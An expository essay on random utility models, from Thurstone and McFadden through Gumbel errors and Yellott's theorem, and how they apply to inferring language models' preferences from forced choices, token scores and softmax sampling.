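# Random utility models for inferring an AI's preferences from its choices

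## Utility, choice and random error

A random utility model is a statistical description of how someone or something chooses among a few options. Each option has a number, called its utility, and the chooser takes the option whose utility is highest at that moment. Part of the utility stays the same from one occasion to the next and part varies at random, so the same chooser can pick differently when offered the same options again. Psychologists devised the idea in the 1920s to measure judgements about weights and handwriting. Economists later used it to predict how people travel to work and what they buy. In the last few years, researchers have begun fitting such models to the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

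Researchers fit random utility models to an AI's choices to find out what it tends to favour when nobody has told it what to favour. This has some practical importance because people now let language models shop and compare products for them. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) propose a field of study for such agents, built on the same split between stable and random utility that economists apply to people. It is hard to know how much of an estimate comes from the AI's choices and how much from the random utility model's assumptions, and which questions about the AI's preferences would remain open however many such choices were observed.

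### One question, twenty answers

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) study how twelve language models choose between investments. In their example question, the model must say which of two portfolios it prefers for the year, replying only "A" or "B". Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies) of 10%. Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

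Suppose someone asks a model this question twenty times, each time in a fresh session so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and it chooses B fourteen times and A six times. (The counts are invented, but mixed answers like these are common.) A chooser with a fixed ranking and no randomness would have given the same answer every time, so the textbook notion of preference, in which one option simply ranks above the other, does not fit. But the answers still seem to carry information, since the model chose B more than twice as often as A.

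The *menu* is the set of options in one question, and a *forced choice* is a prompt that requires the AI to name one of them. The *choice probability* of B is the share of answers that would be B if the question were repeated forever. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, calls such probabilities observable in the sense that the observed frequencies converge on them as the number of repetitions grows. Twenty repetitions give only a rough estimate. A fair coin gives fourteen or more heads in twenty tosses about 6% of the time, so the invented data suggest a preference for B but don't rule out indifference.

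The random utility model explains the mixture by writing the utility of each option as a sum:

U = V + ε

V is the *systematic utility*, the stable part that the analyst wants to estimate, and ε is the random error, which takes a new value for each option on each occasion. Suppose V is 0 for portfolio A and 1 for portfolio B. If the errors on one occasion are 0.3 for A and −0.2 for B, the utilities are 0.3 and 0.8, and the AI chooses B. If the errors on the next occasion are 1.1 and −0.4, the utilities are 1.1 and 0.6, and the AI chooses A, although neither portfolio has changed.

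In general B wins when V(B) + ε(B) exceeds V(A) + ε(A), which is the same as saying that

ε(A) − ε(B) < V(B) − V(A)

The probability of choosing B is therefore the probability that the difference in errors is less than the difference in systematic utilities. The same principle applies when there are more than two options, but B's total utility must then exceed that of every other option.

If both errors come independently from the same distribution, whatever its shape, then an option with a choice probability above one half must have the higher V. That is enough to order the two portfolios, but measuring the distance between them also requires knowing how the errors are distributed. With Gaussian errors, which follow a bell curve, a 70% probability of choosing B puts it ahead of A by 0.74 standard deviations of a single error. With errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve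 that most economists use because it leads to a simple formula, the same 70% gives a lead of 0.66 standard deviations.

### What the error stands for

There are two ways to understand ε, and they have different histories.

In one interpretation of random error, the variation happens inside the chooser. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), observed that a person who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples several times does not always give the same verdict. He concluded that the inner process by which the person reacts to each specimen fluctuates. He had no view on what the process was, and told readers they could call it "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical".

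On the second interpretation, the chooser may have settled preferences, and the randomness reflects what the analyst cannot see. Two commuters with the same income and the same journey may choose differently because one of them has a bad knee. The survey doesn't record knee problems, so their choices look random to the analyst, even though neither commuter hesitated.

McFadden points out that the two readings are formally equivalent: one person who draws new utilities for each choice produces the same choice probabilities as a population of people with fixed but different utilities, sampled at random for each choice. Economists liked this result because it let them use a psychologist's model of wavering judgement while still assuming that each consumer knows what he or she wants.

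The first reading can be almost literally true of a language model. When the prompt stays the same word for word, the language model computes the same scores for the possible answers every time, and the variation comes from the last step, where the software draws an answer at random. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the error in their model as only the noise from this draw. Nobody knows the source of the error in a human subject's choices so precisely.

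The error is harder to interpret when the prompts differ. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) have language models diagnose a series of patients. For each patient, the language model can declare a disease present, declare it absent or defer the decision. Something in one patient's record may make deferral more likely even though the fitted model has no term for it. The paper's definition of the error includes unobserved factors like this as well as any other randomness in the decision.

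The equivalence that pleased economists is a problem here. If the fourteen B answers and six A answers came from twenty different wordings of the portfolio question, the model might have a 70% chance of answering B to every wording, or it might always answer B to fourteen of the wordings and always answer A to the other six. Both cases can produce the same pooled counts, and only repeating each wording many times would distinguish them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study of what a model would pay for particular features, fits a single set of utilities on the grounds that it models one setting of one language model, not a population of people with different tastes. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of differences between choosers, but it does not cover a single model whose answers change with the wording.

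### From handwriting to transport

Thurstone's errors were Gaussian by definition. He defined the scale of judgement as whatever spacing of the specimens makes the fluctuations Gaussian, then argued that experiments could test whether one such spacing worked consistently for all of them. In the simplest version of his law, every specimen has the same spread of error, and the proportion of judgements favouring one specimen over another converts directly into the distance between them. The figure of 0.74 above comes from that version. He also worried whether the errors are independent. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both samples of handwriting, while a very fine sample may make its neighbour look worse.

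In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started from a rule about probabilities rather than from random errors. Under this rule, the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added to the menu. From this axiom he derived a formula in which each option has a positive weight, and its probability of being chosen is its share of the total weight. In 1960 the economist Jacob Marschak, partly in work with H. D. Block, brought both approaches into economics and showed that every model of Luce's type can be derived from a random utility model.

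Economists still lacked a version they could fit to ordinary data. Daniel McFadden supplied one in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper that later appeared in a book, so authors date it to 1972, 1973 or 1974. He let systematic utility depend on measured attributes such as cost and travel time, gave the errors a Gumbel distribution, and showed how to estimate the weight of each attribute from observed choices. In Access Magazine he later described this as a practical way to apply the ideas of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce empirically. Koyejo recounts in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that McFadden used such models to forecast demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it opened. McFadden won the Nobel prize in economics in 2000 for the theory behind these models.

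### Sampled answers and token scores

Researchers who study language models use two kinds of choice data. The first is sampled answers, which anyone with access to a model can collect by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use forced choices. They describe two possible states of the world, ask the model which it would prefer, and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B". The options range from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they ask each question in both orders and combine the counts.

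The number of questions grows quickly with the number of outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asked about each pair ten times, for a total of 102,960 queries. Ten answers per pair is still a coarse measurement. A model whose true choice probability is 0.97 will give ten identical answers about three times in four, and will then look certain. Mazeika and colleagues have 500 outcomes, which make nearly 125,000 pairs, so they use a procedure that picks only the most informative comparisons.

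The second kind of data comes from inside the model. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model computes a number called a *token score* for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed rule turns these scores into probabilities. If a developer releases the model's trained parameters, making it an *open-weight* model, researchers can run it on their own machines and read the scores of "A" and "B" directly. One pass through the model then gives the exact choice probability for that prompt, so researchers don't need to ask the question twenty times.

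Buchanan and Foster read token scores from seven open-weight models and rely mostly on repeated answers for five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

Exact scores do not guarantee a clean measure of preference. The gap between the scores of "A" and "B" reflects any bias toward a letter or its position, as well as the merits of the portfolios, so Buchanan and Foster, too, present each menu a second time with the labels swapped. Even in a forced choice, one of their models, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, put roughly a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two permitted letters.

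Buchanan and Foster chose models that do not reason at length before replying, and they compare the resulting one-token choices to fast, intuitive human judgement. Many current systems write out a chain of reasoning first. The score of "B" then depends on that reasoning, which differs from run to run, so a single reading no longer gives the overall choice probability and the researcher must again count answers across runs.

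### What "preference" means here

At this stage, an AI's "preference" for portfolio B means only that a higher utility for B describes its choices. A weighted coin that landed on a side marked "B" 70% of the time would get the same estimate as an AI that chose B 70% of the time, even though the coin doesn't want anything. Thurstone took a similar view of his human subjects, calling the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct".

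With one menu of two options the description cannot even fail, because some difference in utility will match any choice probability between 0 and 1. It begins to risk something when there are several menus. Suppose a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time. If stable utilities with independent, identically distributed Gaussian errors lie behind these answers, it should pick X over Z about 85% of the time. An observed figure of 50% would count against the description. (Gumbel errors predict about 84%, so the test bears much harder on the stable utilities than on the shape of the errors.)

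Yamin and colleagues look for the losses from a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral that best account for a model's diagnoses, but leave open whether the model behaves like a rational decision-maker with those losses. Buchanan and Foster ask whether a model's default choices are stable enough to be called preferences. Mazeika and colleagues go further and argue that today's models have value systems in a meaningful sense, which requires more evidence than a good fit to forced choices.

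The terms "revealed" and "stated" can mislead. Economists usually say that real purchases reveal preferences, while answers about hypothetical options only state them. Buchanan and Foster call the token their models emit a revealed preference, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe their own, very similar, forced choices as mainly stated preferences. "Stated" seems the better label for both studies, since the options, such as a portfolio or a parrot, are hypothetical.

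The same formulas are also used to train chatbots. Developers commonly show human raters two of a chatbot's replies, record which one they prefer, and fit a random utility model to those choices. The fitted model scores new replies, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Koyejo notes that utility in choice theory corresponds to reward in machine learning. In this *reward modelling*, the choosers are the raters, usually pooled together, so the estimated utilities are theirs. Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating such a reward model with the language model's own values. If the raters prefer short replies, the reward model will score short replies higher, but finding out whether the trained chatbot also prefers them requires giving it a choice.

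## How Gumbel errors produce the multinomial logit

Economists usually assume that each option's error is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution. Under this assumption, the systematic utilities determine the choice probabilities for a menu of any size.

### The Gumbel distribution

The probability that a Gumbel error falls below x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The slope of this function is the density, which shows how likely the error is to land near each value:

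f(x) = exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x))

The density peaks at 0 and has a long right tail. Its mean is about 0.577 (Euler's constant), and its variance is π²/6, or about 1.645, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.28. The nonzero mean doesn't affect choices, because it adds the same amount to every option. The asymmetry matters more, because an analyst who assumes Gumbel errors is assuming that an option sometimes gets a large boost and almost never a large penalty. An error above 3 occurs about once in twenty draws, while an error below −3 occurs about twice in a billion.

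Statisticians also call the Gumbel distribution the type I extreme value distribution, because it describes the largest of many random numbers, such as the highest level a river reaches in a year. Its behaviour under maximisation is useful in a random utility model, where the AI chooses the portfolio with the largest random utility.

### From errors to choice probabilities

In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire assumes that the errors all have the same distribution and are independent across both options and choosers. When one AI answers many times, independence across choosers becomes independence across its answers.

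Take an option i, and suppose for the moment that its error equals some particular number t. Its utility is then V(i) + t. A rival j loses to it if V(j) + ε(j) is less than V(i) + t, which means that ε(j) must be less than t + V(i) − V(j). The distribution function gives the probability of that:

exp(−exp(−(t + V(i) − V(j)))) = exp(−exp(−t) · exp(V(j) − V(i)))

Because the errors are independent, the probability that every rival loses is the product of these terms. Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, so the product is

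exp(−exp(−t) · R)

where R is the sum of exp(V(j) − V(i)) over all the rivals.

That is the answer for a single value of t. To cover all the values that option i's error might take, multiply by the density at t and integrate. The density consists of two factors, exp(−t) and exp(−exp(−t)), and the second of these has exactly the form that a rival with the same V as option i would contribute. It therefore adds 1 to the sum. Writing S for R + 1, which is the sum of exp(V(j) − V(i)) over the whole menu with i included, gives

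P(i) = ∫ exp(−t) · exp(−S · exp(−t)) dt

with t running from minus infinity to infinity. The substitution u = exp(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−S·u) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(V(i)) then gives

P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [sum of exp(V(j)) over the menu]

This is the *multinomial logit*, which is also Luce's formula with exp(V) as each option's weight. The odds between any two options depend only on the difference between their utilities, regardless of which other options are available. This property causes problems when some options closely resemble each other.

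Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, derives the same formula more briefly and credits the result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley. In this derivation, each option has an alarm clock that rings after an exponentially distributed random wait, with option i's clock ringing at an average rate of exp(V(i)). Minus the logarithm of the wait has the same distribution as V(i) plus a Gumbel error, so the option with the highest utility is the one whose clock rings first. The probability that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

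Suppose an AI must choose among three portfolios, X, Y and Z, with systematic utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives choice probabilities of 0.665 for X, 0.245 for Y and 0.090 for Z.

### The expected value of the best option

The same assumptions give the average utility of whichever option the AI picks. The highest utility on the menu falls below some number m only if all of the utilities do. Multiplying those probabilities together, as in the derivation above, shows that the highest utility follows a Gumbel distribution too, shifted to the right by the logarithm of the sum of exp(V). Economists call this logarithm the *log-sum*. The expected maximum utility is therefore

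log[sum of exp(V(j)) over the menu] + 0.577

For the three portfolios, the expected maximum utility is 2.408 + 0.577, or 2.985. With portfolio X alone, it would be 2.577. Adding Y and Z raises it by about 0.41, because the error on one of them is sometimes large enough to lift its utility above X's.

Economists use the log-sum to value a whole menu. NYU Stern's lecture slides, *Discrete Choice Modeling*, divide it by the marginal utility of income to get a consumer's expected benefit in money, up to an unknown constant. This makes sense for a commuter with a bad knee, whose "error" is a real advantage of the bus that the survey didn't record. It makes much less sense if the error is only noise in how an AI produces its answer, since the AI gains nothing when noise changes its answer from X to Z. In that case, the AI would do best by always choosing X, for a utility of 2, and its noisy choices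 average only 1.575. The choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations, so we can't tell from them whether the menu's value is 2.985 or 1.575.

### Menus of two

With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(B) − V(A))))

B is chosen when ε(A) − ε(B) is less than V(B) − V(A), so the probability of choosing B, as a function of V(B) − V(A), is the distribution function of the difference between two Gumbel errors. This difference has a logistic distribution, which is symmetric because subtracting one error from the other cancels their equal skew. Its standard deviation is about 1.81.

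The two-option case is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, but the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it in the 1920s to rate tournament players. Elo chess ratings often use the same curve in different units, with a difference of 1 in V equal to about 174 rating points. Koyejo describes the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to rankings as the main models used in machine learning from preferences.

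The logit formula is convenient because it is easy to invert. The *log-odds* of B over A, meaning the natural logarithm of P(B)/P(A), equal V(B) − V(A) exactly. If an AI chooses B 70% of the time, the estimated utility gap is therefore log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Dividing this by the Gumbel standard deviation of 1.28 gives the lead of 0.66 standard deviations quoted earlier for the same 70%.

### How much the shape of the error matters for pairs

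If Thurstone's Gaussian errors have the same variance as the Gumbel errors, the two assumptions give nearly the same probabilities for a choice between two options. When the better option's utility is higher by 1, its probability of being chosen is 0.731 with Gumbel errors and 0.709 with Gaussian errors. When the gap is 4, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.986. Gaussian errors give the higher probability at this larger gap because the difference between two Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, which has fatter tails than a Gaussian. The relative disagreement about how often the worse option is chosen becomes large at wide gaps. When the gap is 8, the worse option is chosen about once in 3,000 answers with Gumbel errors and about once in 195,000 with Gaussian errors.

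A table in Luce's 1959 book shows how close the two models' predictions for pairs are. According to Yellott, both models fit the pair comparisons that the biologist Richard Dawkins reported in 1969 very well, and so did Dawkins's own quite different model.

Either curve can fit the choices on a single pair, so testing which is right again requires several pairs. Suppose an AI picks X over Y 90% of the time and Y over Z 90% of the time. Gumbel errors then imply that it picks X over Z 98.8% of the time, and Gaussian errors imply 99.5%. Telling these figures apart by counting answers would take more than a thousand repetitions of the question about X and Z, whereas *How AI Systems Think About Education* used ten per pair. Exact probabilities from token scores would distinguish them immediately, provided that the systematic utilities stay the same across the three questions.

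(Researchers who compare estimates across studies have to watch the units. *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables*, an online textbook chapter, notes that estimates from a logit are usually 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as those from the standard Gaussian version, simply because the usual conventions give the errors different spreads.)

### Yellott's theorem

The derivation shows that Gumbel errors are sufficient for Luce's formula. Luce asked whether they are also necessary, and the question stayed open for more than a decade. Yellott found that the answer depends on the size of the menus.

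Choices between pairs can follow the logit formula without Gumbel errors. If we reverse the sign of every Gumbel error, large penalties become more common than large boosts, but the difference between two errors is still logistic, so the probabilities for every pair are unchanged. In 1964 the statistician R. G. Laha constructed another distribution, neither the Gumbel nor its mirror image, whose differences are also logistic. Its mathematical description takes at least a page, and Yellott remarks that "no one would ever be tempted" to build a theory of choice on it. So even unlimited data from pairs, fitting the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, would not show that the errors are Gumbel.

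Gaussian errors are the exception because a theorem Harald Cramér proved in 1936 implies that if the difference between two independent, identically distributed errors is Gaussian, the errors themselves must be Gaussian. Thurstone had assumed this nine years earlier. So if an AI's choices from pairs matched the Gaussian predictions for all possible utilities, the analyst could infer that the errors are Gaussian, provided they are independent and identically distributed.

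Choices from menus of three can identify Gumbel errors where choices from pairs cannot. Yellott proved that independent and identically distributed errors must be Gumbel, up to a shift or a change of units, if the choices from every menu of two or more drawn from at least three options obey Luce's axiom whatever the systematic utilities are. With mirrored Gumbel errors and the same utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the three portfolios, the AI would still pick X over Y 73.1% of the time, Y over Z 73.1% of the time and X over Z 88.1% of the time. On the menu of all three, its choice probabilities would be 0.702, 0.245 and 0.053, compared with 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for ordinary Gumbel errors. The mirrored errors violate Luce's axiom because the odds of Y over Z are 2.7 to 1 when only those two are on offer and about 4.6 to 1 when X is added.

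The gap widens as menus grow. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, imagine a shop with five pairs of running shoes whose systematic utilities run from 0.25 to 2. With Gumbel errors, the least attractive pair gets 7.6% of sales and the most attractive gets 43.7%. With mirrored Gumbel errors, the shares are 3.2% and 52.7%. Gaussian errors of equal variance give shares between these. A firm that assumed the wrong error shape could predict more than twice the actual demand for its least attractive pair.

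Choices between pairs of options can also fail to show whether the chooser has anything like a random utility. In Dawkins's model, each option has a fixed threshold and the chooser's level of excitation fluctuates. The chooser picks at random among the options whose thresholds the excitation exceeds, and waits for another fluctuation if it exceeds none. Yellott shows that no experiment with pairs could distinguish this from a random utility model with exponential errors, but an experiment with three options could. In Dawkins's model, the least preferred of three options is always chosen two-thirds as often as it would be against the favourite alone, however attractive the middle option is. In a random utility model with independent, identically distributed errors, improving the middle option always takes some choices away from the worst one.

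Yellott also found a condition weaker than Luce's axiom that also implies Gumbel errors. Suppose someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then one drink from a menu with ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same both times. If every serving has its own independent error, only Gumbel errors guarantee this. The largest of ten Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single one, shifted to the right by log(10), and the shift is the same for all three drinks. The largest of ten Gaussian errors varies less than a single one, so the drink with the highest V would be chosen more often from the larger menu.

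I would not put much weight on the coffee argument as a reason to believe in Gumbel errors, however plausible the invariance is.

The theorem assumes that each identical cup has its own error. If a chooser regards ten identical cups as one option, the cups all share the same error, and the probability of choosing coffee stays constant whatever the error distribution.

The main theorem also depends on the errors being independent. If the same random amount is added to every option's utility on a given occasion, as when a good mood raises them all equally, no choice changes, but the errors are no longer independent and need not be Gumbel. Yellott concludes that without independence there is "no hope" of recovering the distribution of the errors from choices. The theorem also requires Luce's axiom to hold whatever the systematic utilities are. Three options with equal utilities each get a probability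 of one-third under any independent, identically distributed errors, so an AI that obeys Luce's axiom on one set of options might do so without Gumbel errors. Yellott had conjectured that choices from menus of three would be enough to identify any error distribution, but later found two different types of error that give identical choices from menus of up to three. The result about the Gumbel still holds.

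The lopsided errors also make choices of the worst option differ from a multinomial logit with the systematic utilities reversed. Suppose the AI names the portfolio with the lowest utility, using the same V and the same kind of Gumbel error as when it names the best. It will name X, the favourite, as the worst 5.3% of the time, whereas the reversed logit would give 9.0%. Luce proved in 1959 that, except when all options are equally likely, no distribution of independent, identically distributed errors lets best choices obey his axiom and worst choices obey it with the utilities reversed. Yellott avoids this conflict by supposing that the chooser reverses only V and then adds a Gumbel error as before. An analyst who combines "best" and "worst" questions in one estimate has to decide which account to assume.

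### Why analysts assume Gumbel errors

The main attraction of Gumbel errors is that they give each choice probability a closed form, a short formula the analyst can calculate directly. With independent Gaussian errors and more than two options, a computer has to approximate an integral for each probability, which was a serious obstacle in the 1970s. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) called the logit "extremely attractive because of its computational simplicity", though they proposed a Gaussian alternative because the logit treats similar options unrealistically.

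The logit is also easy to fit. Analysts usually estimate utilities by finding the values that maximize the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability of the observed choices. For a single choice of option i, the log-likelihood is V(i) minus the log-sum. This function is concave, so a computer searching for its maximum can't get stuck at a lower peak. Gaussian errors with a fixed spread also give a concave log-likelihood, so the logit's closed form is its more distinctive advantage.

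Neither convenience is evidence that the errors in an AI's or a person's choices have a Gumbel distribution. Carson and colleagues attribute part of the assumption's popularity to a long-standing belief that Gumbel and independent Gaussian errors give almost identical results, which early researchers could check only on small menus. When they fitted six datasets from econometrics textbooks and well-known papers, mirrored Gumbel errors did better than ordinary ones on all six, and better than Gaussian errors on five. They do not claim that mirrored errors are generally right, and six datasets about human choices are weak evidence about language models. But researchers could make the same comparison for an AI if they offered it menus of three or more options. Mazeika and colleagues could not have distinguished ordinary Gumbel errors from mirrored ones, however many answers they collected, because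 each forced choice was between only two states of the world.

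## Why sampling from a language model is itself a logit model

Gumbel errors are a convenient assumption for human choosers. But when a language model answers a fixed prompt with a single token, its choice probabilities have exactly the form that Gumbel errors would produce, because the software that picks the token computes them with the logit formula.

### The Gumbel-max trick

The rule that turns token scores into probabilities is called the *softmax*. If u(i) is the score of token i, the softmax gives that token the probability

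P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / [sum of exp(u(j)/τ) over the vocabulary]

where τ is the *temperature*, a positive number that the user or developer sets. (Engineers call the scores themselves "logits", which is easily confused with the name of the choice model.)

This is the multinomial logit with V(i) = u(i)/τ. By the derivation in the previous section, adding an independent Gumbel draw ε(i) to each u(i)/τ and taking the largest total would pick token i with the same probability. Multiplying every total by τ doesn't change which is largest, so the software could equally well take the largest value of

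U(i) = u(i) + τ · ε(i)

Computer scientists call this the *Gumbel-max trick*. Buchanan and Foster state it as Proposition 2.1 of their paper and interpret it as a random utility model. In this model, the token score is the systematic utility, and the temperature sets the *scale*, the size of the random errors relative to differences in systematic utility.

Suppose the token "B" scores 2 points more than the token "A", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. At temperature 1 the log-odds of B are 2, so the model answers B with probability 0.881. With the same scores at temperature 0.5, the errors are half as large, the log-odds double to 4, and the probability rises to 0.982. At temperature 2 the log-odds are 1 and the probability is 0.731. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always picks the higher-scoring token, so its answers no longer show whether the gap is 2 points or 0.02.

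Some software does add Gumbel noise. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that divides each score by the temperature, adds a Gumbel draw and keeps the token with the largest total. It does this for speed, since it avoids summing exponentials over the whole vocabulary, and it cut the time per token by up to 10% in the paper's tests. Other software calculates the softmax probabilities and uses one random number between 0 and 1 to pick a token according to them. This method uses no Gumbel draws but produces the same probabilities as the first, so nobody could tell from the answers which one a provider uses.

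A chooser could also produce these probabilities deliberately. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes *perturbed utility* models, in which the chooser picks the probabilities that maximize expected reward plus an extra term. If that term is τ times the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, the best probabilities are again the softmax. So the Gumbel-max trick establishes which probabilities a language model produces without establishing that anything inside the model resembles a wavering utility.

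### What one prompt can show

In *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, conference slides for the same project, Buchanan and Foster (2026) call the match between softmax and logit "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor". They are right, but the equivalence yields no testable predictions about a single prompt.

A random utility model can fit any choice probabilities for a single pair of options or a single larger menu, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen. If V(i) is set to the logarithm of P(i), the multinomial logit reproduces the probabilities exactly. For example, if an AI chooses among three portfolios with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, utilities of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 fit. If the probabilities were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same utilities in reverse order would fit.

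The same problem arises with error distributions other than the Gumbel. *Yogurts Choose Consumers?* (2021), a paper on estimating random utility models, proves under fairly weak conditions that once the analyst fixes the error distribution and sets one option's utility as a reference point, every set of strictly positive choice shares corresponds to exactly one set of utilities. An analyst who assumed Gaussian errors would get somewhat different utilities from the same three portfolios, and they would also fit perfectly.

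The proposition also applies to every token a language model produces, even those no one would call a choice. After the words "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" has a much higher score than "Rome". A random utility model would give "Paris" the higher utility, but it would be odd to conclude that the language model wants the capital to be Paris. The score reflects what the language model has learned about which words follow which. A score for "B" after a question about portfolios might reflect a preference over portfolios, or it might reflect what people usually write in answer to that question. The softmax converts scores to probabilities in the same way in both cases.

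The logit model becomes testable when the same utilities must explain answers to different prompts, as in the earlier tests with X, Y and Z. The number of such tests grows quickly with the number of options. For the 144 education scenarios above, the model must match the log-odds of 10,296 pairs with only 143 independent utility differences, so it could fail in more than ten thousand separate ways.

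Economists impose a similar requirement on random utility models. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) defines a set of choice probabilities as consistent with random utility if one fixed distribution of "choice types", each of which always makes the same choice from a given menu, generates the probabilities on every menu. If the distribution could change from menu to menu, it could match any set of choice probabilities.

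Buchanan and Foster note that a model's ranking within one prompt must be transitive because scores are numbers, and that the real question is whether rankings from separate prompts are consistent with each other. The same distinction applies to whether a third option changes the odds between two others. If a programmer deletes the token "C" from one prompt's scores, the odds of A over B stay the same as a matter of arithmetic. But if the programmer writes a third portfolio into the prompt, the model computes new scores for every token, and the odds of A over B can rise or fall.

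### From token scores to utilities

Buchanan and Foster argue that they observe the utility index directly, where an economist studying people has to infer it from choices under an assumed error distribution. They do gain something here, since the error distribution at a fixed prompt is a known property of the sampling software. But what they observe is a token score, and they need a further assumption to turn it into a utility that they can compare across prompts:

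u(i) = κ · V(i) + ζ

Here V is utility in its own units, such as percentage points of return. The term ζ can differ between prompts but is the same for every token within a prompt, so it cancels out of every score gap. The slope κ is how much the score rises per unit of utility. Buchanan and Foster assume κ is positive and the same for every prompt.

We need a constant slope to compare the strength of preferences. Suppose the score gap is 2 on one menu and 1 on another. If κ is the same for both, the utility gap on the first menu is twice as large. But if the second prompt's layout halves every score gap, the two utility gaps are equal. We can't tell which is true from either prompt alone. The relationship between utility and score must also be linear. If scores rose with utility but levelled off at large differences, we would infer the right order of the options but the wrong distances between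 them.

Buchanan and Foster's robustness checks give some reason to doubt that κ is constant. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the estimate was 0.33 when the prompt listed the portfolios in a compact table and 0.19 when it described them in neutrally worded sentences. They also estimated κ on two sets of menus, one drawn at random and one selected for statistical efficiency, which favours pairs of portfolios with large differences. For all seven open-weight models, κ was 7% to 47% higher on the random menus. We would expect this if scores level off at large utility differences. It could also mean that their formula for a portfolio's utility is wrong, since any estimate of κ depends on that formula.

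When researchers have only sampled answers, κ is also confounded with the temperature τ. The probability of each answer depends on κ/τ, so a model with κ = 1 at temperature 1 has the same answer probabilities as one with κ = 0.5 at temperature 0.5. A researcher who doesn't know the temperature can't recover κ, but can still compare one utility difference with another, because κ/τ multiplies both.

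### Where the exactness ends

The softmax covers the whole vocabulary, but a menu has only a few labels. If a model puts 0.25 on "A", 0.50 on "B" and 0.25 on everything else, researchers usually discard the last 0.25 and rescale the other two probabilities to one-third and two-thirds. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of language models' reliability, calculates its main token-based measure this way. Rescaling preserves the logit form because the Gumbel-max trick also works on any subset of the options, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) notes.

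It may still misstate what the model would have answered. Suppose the discarded quarter is the token "I", and that the model continues it to "I would choose A" nine times out of ten. A model left to finish its sentences would then answer A 47.5% of the time instead of 33%. The first token can also be a valid label but mean something else, as in "A possible answer could be C", an example from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025). *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first tokens and full written answers disagreed badly in models trained to follow instructions, and warned that first tokens are especially unreliable for sensitive questions that a model may refuse.

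A common remedy is *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. Buchanan and Foster began each open-weight model's reply with "I choose Option", so that a label was the natural next word. Most of these models then put almost all their probability on the labels, but the large Llama model still did not.

A label can also correspond to several tokens. A vocabulary may contain "A" with and without a space before it, as well as lower-case versions, and the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 has seven tokens that Buchanan and Foster count as A. They add up the probabilities, which is equivalent to giving the label a combined score of

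τ · log[sum of exp(u(r)/τ) over the label's tokens r]

Summing the probabilities of the tokens that express each option keeps the logit form at any one temperature, but an option's combined score then depends on the temperature. Suppose A has two tokens that each score 1 and B has one token that scores 1.5. The model answers A 55% of the time at temperature 1 but 42% of the time at temperature 0.5, so lowering the temperature reverses the apparent preference.

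Many systems also use *top-p* sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p and never picks the others. If the threshold is 0.9, a model that gives B a softmax probability of 0.89 will answer B 89% of the time, but a model that gives it 0.91 will answer B every time. In a logit model, a probability of zero would require a utility of minus infinity. The proof of the Gumbel-max trick in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) assumes that no probability is zero. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by setting p to 1, which keeps every token.

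Written reasoning causes a larger departure, and researchers can't remove it by changing a setting. If a model reasons before it answers, its probability of answering B is an average over all the reasoning texts it might have written, weighted by how likely each one is. The softmax holds exactly after any one text, but the average is a mixture of logits, which generally differs from the logit of the average utilities.

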